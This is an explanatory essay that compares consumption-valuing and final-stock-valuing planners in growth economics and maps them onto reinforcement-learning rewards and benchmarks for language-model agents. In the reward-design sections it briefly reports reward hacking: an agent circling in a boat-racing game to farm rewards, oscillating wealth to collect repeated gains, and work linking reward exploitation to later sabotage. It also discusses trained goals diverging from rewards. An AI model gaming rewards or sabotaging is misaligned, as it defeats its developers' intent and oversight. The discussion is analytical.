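The last row of the table uses the formula for the flow-utility planner's growth rate, (r − ρ)/θ. A discount rate (ρ) of 0.1 and a curvature (θ) of 1.5 reproduce the row's figures, since (0.59 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.327 and (0.95 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.567. The gap between 0.327 and the published 0.32 is small enough to come from rounding.

A discount rate of 10% halves the weight on utility every seven years, which is far more impatience than most people would defend on ethical grounds. One possible justification is a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, which adds to the discount rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* mentions existential risk and political instability as reasons the rate might be high. The curvature of 1.5 is less unusual. The series cites estimates between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35.

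Curvature, which makes the planner reluctant to sacrifice for richer people later, also accounts for about three quarters of the drop in growth from 0.59 to 0.327 a year. Without discounting, growth would still be only 0.39.

Over 20 years, even a modest change in the growth rate has a very large effect on the stock. In the next table, the return stays at 0.59 and the discount rate at 0.1.

| Planner | Growth rate | Growth of the stock over 20 years | Terminal-stock planner's stock ÷ this planner's stock |
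|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-stock | 0.59 | 133,000-fold | 1 |
| Flow-utility, θ = 1 | 0.49 | 18,000-fold | 7.4 |
| Flow-utility, θ = 1.5 | 0.327 | 690-fold | 190 |
| Flow-utility, θ = 2 | 0.245 | 130-fold | 990 |

With θ = 1.5, the flow-utility planner ends with about 1/190 of the terminal-stock planner's stock, but it has still multiplied its own stock nearly 700-fold. The terminal-stock planner reaches that size after 11 years, nine years sooner. Growth this large therefore does not show that a planner puts no value on consumption.

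At θ = 0.5, the difference would nearly disappear. The threshold (1 − θ)r would be about 0.3, well above a discount rate of 0.1, so in a long plan the planner would consume almost nothing until about the last decade.

Both tables are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also describes the move to that mix from today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. Binder uses energy to measure the economy's overall size, because every industry needs it and its supply is slow to expand. In the version below, plants run day and night, and consumption never falls below today's level even if that means saving less than the stated share.

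| Share of output saved | Years to double energy output, no construction delay | Years to double, half-year delay | Years to quadruple, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Without construction delays, energy output would double in less than six years even if people consumed 80% of output. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make machinery and metals are too small at first to use the extra resources. For the first few years, a planner who saves 70% would therefore build up the energy supply about as fast as one who saves everything possible. The one-good model leaves out this limit because any output in it can become capital immediately.

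Binder chose these fixed saving rates because he saw no good reason to trust any particular model of saving. Industry statistics can show how fast machines could multiply, but not how much people would choose to consume. A military race would raise saving, while attractive new consumer goods or a fear that there might be no future to save for would lower it. Ramsey's approach needs values for ρ and θ, and it isn't clear how to choose them, or whether the approach describes saving at all in an economy that is changing so fast. The 0.32 and 0.57 are therefore much less secure than the 0.59 and 0.95 above them, because they depend on one choice of ρ and θ.

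In the article, Binder gives a simpler example of an economy that reinvests half its output and would double every 20 months. Its consumption would double at the same rate, so people could live far better every few years while the stock kept growing.

### When land, energy or materials run short

In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2020) note that basic physics rules out endless exponential growth. A linear technology can describe growth only until something like land or energy becomes scarce.

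Scarcity would probably lower the return at first. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Ignoring construction delays, growth at full reinvestment would be 0.79 a year with today's fuels, 0.50 with nuclear power, and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. If every kind of mining, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much capital, growth would be 0.17.

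As the return falls, the terminal-stock planner's growth rate becomes a larger multiple of the flow-utility planner's. At a return of 0.17, the terminal-stock planner's stock still grows at 0.17 a year, while that of a flow-utility planner with ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5 grows at about 0.04. When the return reaches 0.1, the flow-utility planner stops accumulating, at the modified golden rule, while the terminal-stock planner continues to the save-everything ceiling.

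How much further that is depends on how gradually returns fall. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources currently receive less than 5% of income. If land's share were 5% and capital supplied the rest, output would be proportional to k^0.95, and a thousandfold increase in capital would lower output per unit of capital by only 29%. The economy would look almost linear for a very long time. But the same slow decline would leave the two planners' final positions much further apart than in the running example. With depreciation of 5% and a discount rate of 2%:

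| Exponent on capital | Save-everything ceiling ÷ golden-rule stock | Save-everything ceiling ÷ stock at which the flow-utility planner settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 2,300 |

With an exponent of 0.95, a planner who doesn't discount stops building at a stock within a factor of three of the terminal-stock planner's. A planner who discounts at 2% stops much earlier, when the return falls to 2%. The stock would have to grow more than 800-fold from there to bring the return down to zero.

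Better technology can sustain growth even when land is fixed. In Trammell and Korinek's version, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by land's share. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year.

Some resource constraints limit total use over time rather than the size of the economy at any one date. *Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Bounded Processes* (2020) contains an example with linear utility, a return of 1 per period and a lower discount rate. Without a resource constraint, no plan over an infinite horizon is best, because it is always better to delay consumption further. The example caps the discounted total of the stock over all time. One best plan is then to invest everything until a certain date and consume all output after that. With a discount rate of 0.5, a starting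 stock of 1 and a cap of 10, the stock grows ninefold in 2.2 periods and then stays constant.

If the limit is abrupt and applies to the stock itself, the two goals can lead to the same stock. In *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025), production is linear up to a maximum level of capital. A sufficiently patient planner invests until the economy reaches that maximum in finite time, then keeps consumption constant at the golden-rule level, despite discounting the future. Less patient planners let capital decline, and the most impatient stop investing altogether. A terminal-stock planner would reach the maximum sooner, but would then have no use for the output that the patient flow-utility planner consumes every year.

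## When the agent is also paid for what it holds

Many goals lie between the two pure cases. A family may enjoy its meals and also enjoy owning land. A fund manager may draw an income from the fund every year and collect a bonus that depends on what is left at the end. Both value consumption and the stock, but the family gets utility from the stock every day while the manager gets it once, and this difference in timing matters a lot.

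### Utility from owning

In 1968 the economist Mordecai Kurz put the capital stock into the planner's utility alongside consumption. In the simplest version the two parts add up, and the planner maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) [u(c) + v(k)] dt,

where v(k) is the utility of owning a stock of k.

Besides the f′(k) − δ that it adds to yearly consumption, one more unit of capital now adds v′(k) to utility every year, which is worth as much to the planner as v′(k)/u′(c) units of consumption. The planner settles where the two benefits together equal the discount rate:

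f′(k) = δ + ρ − v′(k)/u′(c).

Without the last term, this is the modified golden rule. The pleasure of owning capital acts like an extra return on it or, equivalently, a lower discount rate.

Rehme (2011), in *‘Love of Wealth’ and Economic Growth*, works out the case where both parts are logarithmic, so that yearly utility is log c + β log k and β is the weight on wealth. The extra return is then βc/k. With output of k^α, and with consumption equal to whatever keeps the stock constant, the resting stock is

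k = [(α + β) / ((1 + β)δ + ρ)]^(1/(1−α)).

In the running example, with a discount rate of 5%:

| Weight on wealth β | Resting stock | Yearly consumption | Return on capital after depreciation | Years for the starting stock's influence to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 1.52 | 5.0% | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 1.61 | 3.1% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 17.2 | 1.72 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 1.66 | −1.3% | 12.0 |
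| 2 | 39.8 | 1.42 | −2.1% | 14.3 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 0.58 | −3.1% | 18.7 |
| No limit | 89.4 | 0 | −3.3% | 20.8 |

At β = 0.5 the planner settles exactly at the golden rule. A planner with a 5% discount rate needs a 5% return, and at a stock of 17.2 the pleasure of owning capital provides all of it, since 0.5 × 1.72/17.2 = 0.05. In general, the planner settles at the golden rule when β = αρ/((1−α)δ), which is ten times the discount rate in this economy. With a 2% discount rate the weight needed is only 0.2, and with no discounting any positive weight takes the stock above the golden-rule level.

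The bottom row is the terminal-stock planner's path. If utility comes only from owning the stock, the planner saves everything, because that gives the largest stock at every date, including the last. So with one good, a planner who cares about the stock at every date behaves the same as one who cares only about the final stock, as long as neither values consumption.

A modest taste for wealth can eventually leave people with more to consume. Suppose a planner has settled at 6.1 units and then acquires a weight on wealth of 0.5. Consumption drops at once from 1.52 a year to about 0.86, returns to 1.52 after roughly 21 years, and then rises towards 1.72. Rehme suggests that such a change in taste might help explain the high investment rates of China and India, or the start of the Industrial Revolution, but doesn't test the idea against data.

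When a planner values only consumption, lowering the discount rate toward zero raises long-run consumption. Yang and Zhang (2021) show in *Consumption, Wealth, Frugality, and Long-Run Growth* that when the planner also values wealth, long-run consumption is highest at an intermediate degree of patience. In the running example with β = 0.5, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% raises the planner's holdings from 17.2 to 26.0 units of capital but reduces long-run consumption from 1.72 to 1.66.

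### Is a stock above the golden rule a mistake?

Rehme's argument that no best plan exists once the weight on wealth passes the golden-rule value (0.5 here) is flawed, so it doesn't make the lower half of the table meaningless. The argument relies on the condition that the discounted value of the stock must shrink to zero over time, which rules out pointless postponement. At a resting point the stock and its price are constant, so discounting shrinks their product to zero on either side of the golden rule. Rehme splits this discounted value into factors and requires one of them to shrink to zero. Above the golden rule that factor grows without limit, but the factor it multiplies shrinks faster. Yang and Zhang use a different utility function and find resting stocks on both sides of the golden rule.

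The Phelps-Koopmans theorem still applies to consumption. At β = 1 the planner holds 26.5 units forever, although cutting the stock to 17.2 would allow more consumption now and in every later year. The planner refuses to cut because that would mean owning less. Consuming the 9.3 units freed by an immediate cut would add at most 5.6 to utility, even if the last unit consumed were worth as much as the first. In every later year, utility would be 0.39 lower, because the extra consumption would not make up for the pleasure lost by holding a smaller stock. Discounted at 5%, these losses add up to 7.9.

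Whether this counts as waste therefore depends on whether the pleasure of owning counts as a benefit. If a planner represents the public but only the planner enjoys owning the wealth, the cut would make the public better off.

### What economists explained with it

Heng-fu Zou connected Kurz's model to Max Weber's idea of a spirit of capitalism, in which people pursue wealth for its own sake. *The spirit of capitalism and long-run growth* used the model to explain why countries save and grow at different rates. Zou attributed these differences to people's tastes, whereas the growth theories of the time explained them by dropping diminishing returns. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior*, a later paper by Zou, examined household saving. If people save only to spend later, the old should run down their wealth, and if they save for their heirs, those with children should save differently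 from those without. Neither pattern showed up clearly in the data. Households that enjoy owning wealth would behave much more like real ones, and the same taste could explain why the rich save so much.

Luo, Nie and Zou (2021) later extended the idea to financial markets in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*. They find that a desire for wealth for its own sake lowers the real interest rate, raises the extra return on shares over safe assets, and makes consumption more unequal. In *Romer Meets Weber-Schumpeter*, Wang and Zou add this desire to a model of growth through invention, where it helps prevent stagnation when skilled people are scarce.

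Yang and Zhang use a taste for wealth to fix a numerical weakness of the standard model. They take textbook values for depreciation, technical progress and the other inputs, and ask what tastes would keep the saving rate constant over time. With no taste for wealth, the curvature of utility has to be 17.5, far above most estimates, and people save only 5.7% of output. With a moderate taste for wealth, a curvature of 4 is enough and the saving rate is 25%. This is weak evidence that people have the taste, since Yang and Zhang choose its strength to produce a realistic saving rate. Testing the theory would require measuring the taste separately.

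With linear technology, a taste for wealth changes the growth rate. If both parts of utility are logarithmic, the planner consumes a share ρ/(1 + β) of the stock each year, just as a planner with no taste for wealth and a discount rate of ρ/(1 + β) would. At a return of 5% and a discount rate of 6%, a planner who values only consumption lets the stock shrink by 1% a year. If the planner also values wealth, with β = 1, the stock grows by 2% a year. *Risk, the spirit of capitalism and growth* finds that when returns are risky, a taste for capital always makes people more patient but can make them more or less willing to bear risk, so growth may speed up or slow down.

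### Several places to settle

The logarithmic example has one resting stock for each weight. The literature is confusing on whether there can be more than one. In *Some Results on the Uniqueness of Steady States in Multisector Models*, Brock credits Kurz with producing several by adding wealth to utility, but Yang and Zhang report that Bose disproved Kurz's claim in 1971.

Whatever was wrong with the original claim, several resting stocks are possible. Suppose that each unit of stock adds 0.016 to utility every year however many units there are, that the curvature of consumption utility is 5, and that the discount rate is 20%. In the running example, the planner can then rest wherever

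(1/3)k^(−2/3) − 0.05 + 0.016·c⁵ = 0.20.

Three stocks satisfy this: 1.9, 7.9 and 24.9. The middle one is a dividing line. A planner who starts with 7 units runs the stock down to 1.9, while one with the same tastes and technology who starts with 9 builds it up to 24.9, well past the golden rule.

When the capital stock is small, people consume so little that they value an extra unit of consumption far more than the pleasure of owning an extra unit of capital. That pleasure then adds only about 3% a year to the return on capital. At a stock of 24.9 units, people have plenty to consume, and the pleasure of owning adds 21%. As the stock grows, adding to it becomes more attractive relative to consumption, until diminishing returns offset this effect.

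Returns diminish throughout in this example, whereas earlier examples of a dividing line in this economy needed returns that rise at first. In *History Dependence and Global Dynamics in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, Deissenberg, Feichtinger and colleagues describe this as the less familiar way for the starting point to determine the outcome. The tastes in the example are extreme, though, and with more ordinary curvature and discounting the running example is much less likely to have more than one resting stock.

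### A bonus on the last day

Now suppose the planner values consumption at every date and also receives B(k(T)) for the stock left on the last day, discounted like everything else:

∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) dt + e^(−ρT) B(k(T)).

The bonus doesn't affect the choice between consuming at one date and consuming at a slightly later one, so the Euler condition is the same as before. What changes is the end, because the planner now chooses the final stock instead of having to leave a set amount. On the last day, a unit of the good is worth u′(c) if people consume it and B′(k) if they leave it, and the planner shifts units from one use to the other until

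u′(c(T)) = B′(k(T)).

With a fixed factor, this affects only the closing stretch of a long plan. In the running example with a 5% discount rate, the influence of anything that happens on the last day halves with every 4.4 years counted back from it, at least near the turnpike. A larger bonus pulls the final stock further away and so takes longer to prepare for. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the bonus is linear, paying b for each unit left:

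| Bonus per unit b | Consumption rate on the last day | Final stock | Years before the end when the stock moves more than 10% from 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1.52 | 6.1 | Never |
| 2 | 0.50 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52 | 55 |

A unit of capital is already worth 0.66 at the modified golden rule, so a planner offered a bonus of 0.66 per unit stays there to the end. Above a bonus of 10, each tenfold increase lengthens the closing stretch by a little under 30 years. With a bonus of 1,000 per unit, the closing stretch would take up most of a 100-year plan, but in a 1,000-year plan the stock would still be near 6.1 most of the time.

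This depends on discounting the bonus. If the planner discounts consumption at 5% a year but gives the bonus full weight however long the plan is, each unit left at the end of a T-year plan counts e^(0.05T) times as much, relative to consumption on the last day, as it would with a discounted bonus. Consumption must then fall to a tiny level by the end. Near the ceiling it falls by about 8.3% a year, so this decline takes roughly 0.05/0.083, or 60%, of a very long plan. The planner would spend about the first two fifths of the plan near the modified golden rule and most of the rest near the save-everything ceiling.

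### When the bonus takes over

With linear technology and a return r above the discount rate, even a discounted bonus can govern the whole plan. A unit invested with τ years left grows to e^(rτ) units by the last day. After discounting, the linear bonus on those units is worth b·e^((r−ρ)τ) today. The planner consumes only up to the point where an extra unit of consumption is worth the same, which with logarithmic utility means

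c = e^(−(r−ρ)τ)/b.

The further away the last day is, the less the planner consumes. The current stock doesn't appear in the formula, so a planner who finds twice as much capital invests all of the extra.

To pay for this consumption over a plan of T years, the planner must set aside

e^(−(r−ρ)T) × (1 − e^(−ρT)) / (bρ)

of the starting stock, and everything else grows untouched until the end. Take a return of 5%, a discount rate of 2%, a starting stock of 10 and a bonus of 1 per unit. With 200 years to go, the planner consumes 0.0025 a year. Without the bonus, the same planner would consume about 0.2.

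A concave bonus can have the opposite effect. If the planner receives 100 × log k(T), each extra unit of final stock is worth less than the one before. Growth no longer raises the value of the bonus relative to consumption, and discounting steadily lowers it.

| Length of plan | Share of the starting stock that goes to the final stock, linear bonus | Same share, logarithmic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 29% | 54% |
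| 100 years | 78% | 24% |
| 200 years | 98.8% | 3.6% |
| 300 years | 99.9% | 0.5% |

As the horizon lengthens, the planner with the linear bonus acts almost as if only the terminal stock mattered, while the planner with the logarithmic bonus acts almost as if only flow utility mattered.

The dividing line is a particular level of curvature. Suppose the value of an extra final unit falls as k^(−φ), so that φ is the curvature of the bonus. If nearly everything goes to the final stock, that stock is proportional to e^(rT), and a unit of starting capital adds an amount to the discounted bonus that is proportional to

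e^((r − ρ − φr)T).

This grows with the horizon only if φ is below 1 − ρ/r, which is 0.6 here. When it grows, consumption has to become ever scarcer to remain worth having. The bonus dominates a long plan if its curvature is below both this threshold and the curvature of consumption utility. If consumption utility has the lower curvature, consumption dominates instead, though the planner may postpone most of it until near the end.

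### Both payoffs in a risky market

Bian and Zheng (2018), in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model*, find a threshold of the same kind for an investor. The investor divides wealth between a safe and a risky asset, spends some of it on consumption, and values both that consumption and the wealth left at the end. In this literature, the turnpike property means that when the end is far off, the investor should put a fixed fraction of wealth into the risky asset, regardless of the amount of wealth.

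The threshold with a risky asset depends only on the safe interest rate r, the discount rate ρ and the Sharpe ratio, which is the risky asset's return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. If the risky asset earns no more than the safe rate, the threshold becomes 1 − ρ/r, as in the economy without risk.

In their numerical example, the threshold is a curvature of 0.5. An investor with only one of the two goals would hold a fraction of wealth in the risky asset equal to 1 divided by the curvature, borrowing if the result is above 1. With a safe interest rate of 2%, an investor with both goals holds:

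| Curvature for final wealth | Curvature for consumption | 1 year left | 25 years left | 100 years left | Limit for a distant end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.61 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the second row, final wealth governs only if the plan is very long. With 25 years left, the investor holds 1.67, close to the 1.5 they would hold if only consumption mattered. With 200 years left, they hold 2.98. In the third row, both curvatures are above the threshold, so consumption governs even though final wealth has the lower curvature.

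An investor who cares only about final wealth has a turnpike under much weaker conditions. Roughly, utility only has to behave like a power of wealth when wealth is large. If the investor also values consumption, the turnpike can disappear. When both curvatures are above the threshold and consumption utility is not exactly a power function, the fraction of wealth in the risky asset generally depends on current wealth, however long the horizon. Heavy discounting makes this more likely, because utility from remote final wealth then has almost no weight and the investor's choices depend on what they can afford to consume soon. Bian and Zheng therefore call the turnpike property with both consumption and final wealth "fundamentally different" from the one with final wealth alone.

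Consumption generally has no turnpike of this kind, even when investment does. For the investor in the second row, consumption in a very long plan is proportional to the square root of wealth, so quadrupling wealth only doubles consumption.

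## How the rewards given to AI agents correspond to these goals

Economists give a planner its goal by writing down a formula. Developers of AI agents often use rewards, numbers that the training process assigns to what an agent does. This method is called reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of its use on large language models (LLMs), sets out the standard terms. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment then produces a reward and a new state. A complete run is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards:

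G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, while at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps later counts 35% as much as one now. Training makes the actions that led to high returns more likely.

If each reward is the utility of what people consume in that step, the return is a step-by-step version of the flow-utility objective. If every reward is zero except the last, which equals the final stock, the return is the terminal-stock objective.

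### Paying for wealth in instalments

It would be easy to conclude that an agent with a reward at every step must have a flow-utility objective. But when the reward arrives and what it pays for are separate choices. Suppose a developer pays an agent at every step for its gain in wealth, and wealth goes from 8 to 12, then 20, then 30. The rewards are 4, 8 and 10. They add up to 22, which is final wealth minus initial wealth. For any path,

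(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_T − W_(T−1)) = W_T − W₀.

Each level in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, which makes this a telescoping sum. The agent can't change W₀, so the plan with the highest return is the one with the most wealth at the end. This agent therefore has a terminal-stock objective even though it receives rewards continuously. Conversely, a developer could record the utility of consumption throughout an episode and give the agent the total as a single reward on the last step. That agent would have a flow-utility objective.

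The cancellation requires the developer to penalize losses as well as reward gains. Otherwise an agent could alternate its wealth between 8 and 12 and collect a reward of 4 on every rise. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) contains a similar calculation for an agent on a grid. If only gains counted, stepping back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares would be worth up to about 2.0 at γ = 0.99. The survey describes a real case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

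Discounting also stops the sum from cancelling completely. With γ below 1, the rewards for gains in wealth add up to

γ^(T−1)·W_T − W₀ + (1 − γ)(W₁ + γW₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·W_(T−1)).

The agent now values the wealth it holds at every date as well as the wealth it ends with, much like a planner who enjoys owning capital. With one good, the best plan is still to save everything. With several goods, the agent might choose a mix that grows quickly at first, even if another mix would end larger.

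### Reward shaping

A slightly different payment telescopes exactly even with discounting. Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so developers often add small payments for progress. Let the potential Φ(s) be a score for how promising state s is. In potential-based reward shaping, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over T steps these extra rewards add γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return. In an endless episode with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, so every plan from the same starting state receives the same extra amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such rewards therefore never change which plans are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives their converse, that an extra reward which depends only on the move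 from one state to the next, and which leaves the best plans unchanged in every environment, must take this form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward.

Rewarding an agent for gains in wealth changes the best plan, even though it resembles shaping with wealth as the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when episodes end, shaping leaves the best plan unchanged only if every terminal state has a potential of zero. To meet this condition in the example with no discounting, the developer would have to subtract 30 at the end, leaving the agent with a total of −8 whatever it had done. Without that subtraction, the agent keeps the reward for its final wealth, which creates the terminal-stock objective.

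Wealth can also violate the condition for endless episodes. With a linear technology, wealth has no upper limit, so the final term need not go to zero. At a return of 5% and a discount rate of 2%, the discounted value of wealth grows by 3% a year if none of it is consumed.

### Which reward leads to which stock

If we sort rewards by what they are given for, each planner from the earlier sections has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. The stocks below are for the running example, which has a fixed factor, and assume a long enough horizon.

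| What the reward pays for | How the rewards add up | Stock the agent approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Final wealth, paid once | One reward | 89.4, the save-everything ceiling |
| Gain in wealth at each step | Undiscounted sum | 89.4, the save-everything ceiling |
| Utility of consumption at each step | Long-run average | 17.2, the golden rule |
| Utility of consumption at each step | Sum discounted at 5% a year | 6.1, the modified golden rule |
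| log c + log k at each step | Sum discounted at 5% a year | 26.5 |

The last row is the case of utility from wealth, with equal weights on consumption and the stock.

The average-reward criterion divides total reward by the number of steps and lets that number grow without limit. It leads to the golden rule but ignores what happens in any finite period. An agent that wasted its first thousand years and then moved to the golden-rule level of 17.2 would have the same average as one that went there directly. The overtaking criterion would rank the direct plan higher.

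### Converting γ into a yearly discount rate

The discount factor applies to a step, while the economists' discount rate applies to a year. If a step lasts Δ years, γ = e^(−ρΔ), so

ρ = −ln(γ)/Δ.

A common-looking value such as 0.99 can therefore describe a patient planner or an extremely impatient one:

| Length of a step at γ = 0.99 | Yearly discount rate ρ | Resting stock | Share of the golden-rule stock |
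|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.010 | 13.1 | 76% |
| One month | 0.12 | 2.7 | 16% |
| One week | 0.52 | 0.44 | 2.6% |
| One day | 3.7 | 0.027 | 0.16% |

With daily steps, a developer who wanted a discount rate of 1% a year would need a γ of about 0.99997.

For a language-model agent, a step is often a word fragment or a tool call and has no fixed duration. Waiting a month for a delivery might take one step, while writing a short program might take fifty. Discounting each step therefore penalises taking more steps, regardless of how much calendar time they take.

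### How developers train language-model agents

Most developers avoid the issue by not discounting. The survey found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, which is possible because episodes end. The reward usually comes only at the end of an episode, for instance when a program checks whether an answer is correct.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the longer episodes of agents with older training on human preferences, in which an episode ended after a single response. An agent acts, sees the result and acts again. But a single final reward is still standard. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the last word fragment of a run receives a reward, and the earlier ones receive zero. For such cases, *SLEA-RL* (2026) gives the return for an action at step t as γ^(T−t)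 times the final reward, so every action gets equal credit when γ = 1.

A single undiscounted reward on the last day has the same timing as a terminal-stock objective, but most training gives the reward for completing a task, such as fixing a bug, rather than for the size of a final stock. Because the task is either complete or not, the agent has no use for resources beyond what it requires, like the planner who wants 500 units and gains nothing from a 501st.

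Developers usually limit episodes by turns, each of which is one round of acting and seeing the result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a maximum number of turns followed by a check of the outcome. *T1* (2026) trains a 122-billion-parameter agent on tasks that can take more than 300 turns. Nothing that happens after the episode affects the reward, so a machine that would pay for itself in ten years is worthless in an episode that covers one day.

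Rewards along the way are becoming more common because an agent learns little from a single final reward when every attempt fails. *T1* uses a frequent reward based on running the agent's work. *PGPO* (2026) uses differences in potential to divide a final reward among individual steps. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 training environments that measure progress and used potential-based shaping to turn that progress into a reward at each step.

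In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use apps on a user's behalf. Suppose a user wants a wake-up alarm moved earlier and two other alarms turned off. After every turn, ProCredit runs the three automatic checks that decide whether the agent has succeeded. The agent earns half of any increase in the fraction passed, and loses the same amount if it undoes that progress. An attempt that completes two of the three changes earns 1/3, and one that completes all three earns 1/2 plus 1 for success. As with gains in wealth, the rewards for progress telescope, and the developers leave out the final charge. But here the potential can never exceed 1, so there is no incentive to keep accumulating.

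The same study is one of the few to compare discount factors. Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 others:

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68% | 72% |
| 9 billion | 68% | 78% |
| 35 billion | 65% | 79% |

With γ below 1, an early action gets less credit the longer the attempt lasts, so the models learned to use fewer turns. The two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than those of models trained on final success alone, and most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard tasks. Discounting made these agents cut their work short, but the tasks gave them nothing to save or consume.

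### Why a model's goal may differ from its reward

A developer who knows exactly what is rewarded in training still does not know that the trained model has it as a goal, because training strengthens whatever produced high rewards, and many different goals can produce the same actions. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore uses "reward" for what the training environment gives an agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. An agent that was never rewarded for later episodes during training might still have goals that extend to them.

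In the growth models, a planner who values only consumption and one who values only the final stock can both invest everything for most of a plan. Someone who watched only those years couldn't tell which goal a planner had.

A flawed reward can also cause a model's goals to differ from its reward. The survey cites work by Taylor and colleagues suggesting that models which learn to exploit flaws in a reward may later behave worse in other ways, including sabotage. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out how patient or acquisitive it is.

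### Choices between money now and money later

The simplest tests of patience come from psychology. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked 12 models to choose between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They also told the models to play various roles, or to favour the present or the future. The answers implied discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini covered nearly that whole range when told to change their orientation. Both became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario. Some other models gave identical answers every time, and a few answered almost at random.

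This test can't distinguish between the degrees of patience that matter for the modified golden rule. Turning 19 cents into 20 in four weeks is a return of about 67% a year, so planners with discount rates of 5% and 50% would both wait.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire and found models three to eight times more patient than people. In the questionnaire's formula, a payment loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days. People averaged a k of about 0.013, or 77 days, while the models' values were below 0.005, or more than 200 days. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

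The study's other test is closer to planning with a fixed end date. A model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller payment could arrive before such a deadline. The small model the study focused on chose the payment that would arrive too late about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Among the 30 models tested on 960 prompts, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

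*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave AI models a choice between a smaller payment today and a later payment of $25, $55 or $85. A consistent discounter chooses the later payment more often when the premium is larger or the wait is shorter. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Assigning a model a single discount rate is therefore risky, because a different prompt may produce a different rate.

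### Running a business for its final value

Business simulations test what models do with resources over many decisions. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It is told to finish with as much money as possible, which is a terminal-stock objective. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of 1.43 million yuan, about 14 times its starting money, while four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. *Business Arena* (2026) scores agents on final net worth. It started 15 models with $80,000. The best averaged $188,488 and the worst $20,856, and 51% of runs lost money.

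Other simulations score a flow. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), models run a coffee roaster for 90 days and try to maximise net income. If the owner neither adds nor withdraws money, total net income over the 90 days equals the change in the firm's net worth, so this is the same kind of goal as maximising a final balance.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, use that identity directly. Their agents buy produce for a wholesaler for 90 days, and the score is the value of the business at the end minus its value at the start. The final value includes a deduction for customers who have reduced their orders after missed deliveries. Without this deduction, an agent would have reason to neglect customers in the closing days, because it could lose their goodwill without lowering its score.

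Although the score rewards accumulation, the models invested too little. Only 3 of 16 beat a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, compared with $10,795 for a scripted expert. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail bought between 5% and 42% less produce than the fixed rule, and the runs that bought less earned less. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast. The agents had no way to consume anything, so their low stocks reflect poor planning rather than a preference for consumption.

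Bansal and colleagues also tried training a smaller model on a daily measure of how well it restocked single items. The daily scores rose but performance over the 90 days fell. This shows that frequent rewards can hurt performance when they do not add up to the final result, though the daily reward differed from the 90-day score in both what it measured and when it arrived.

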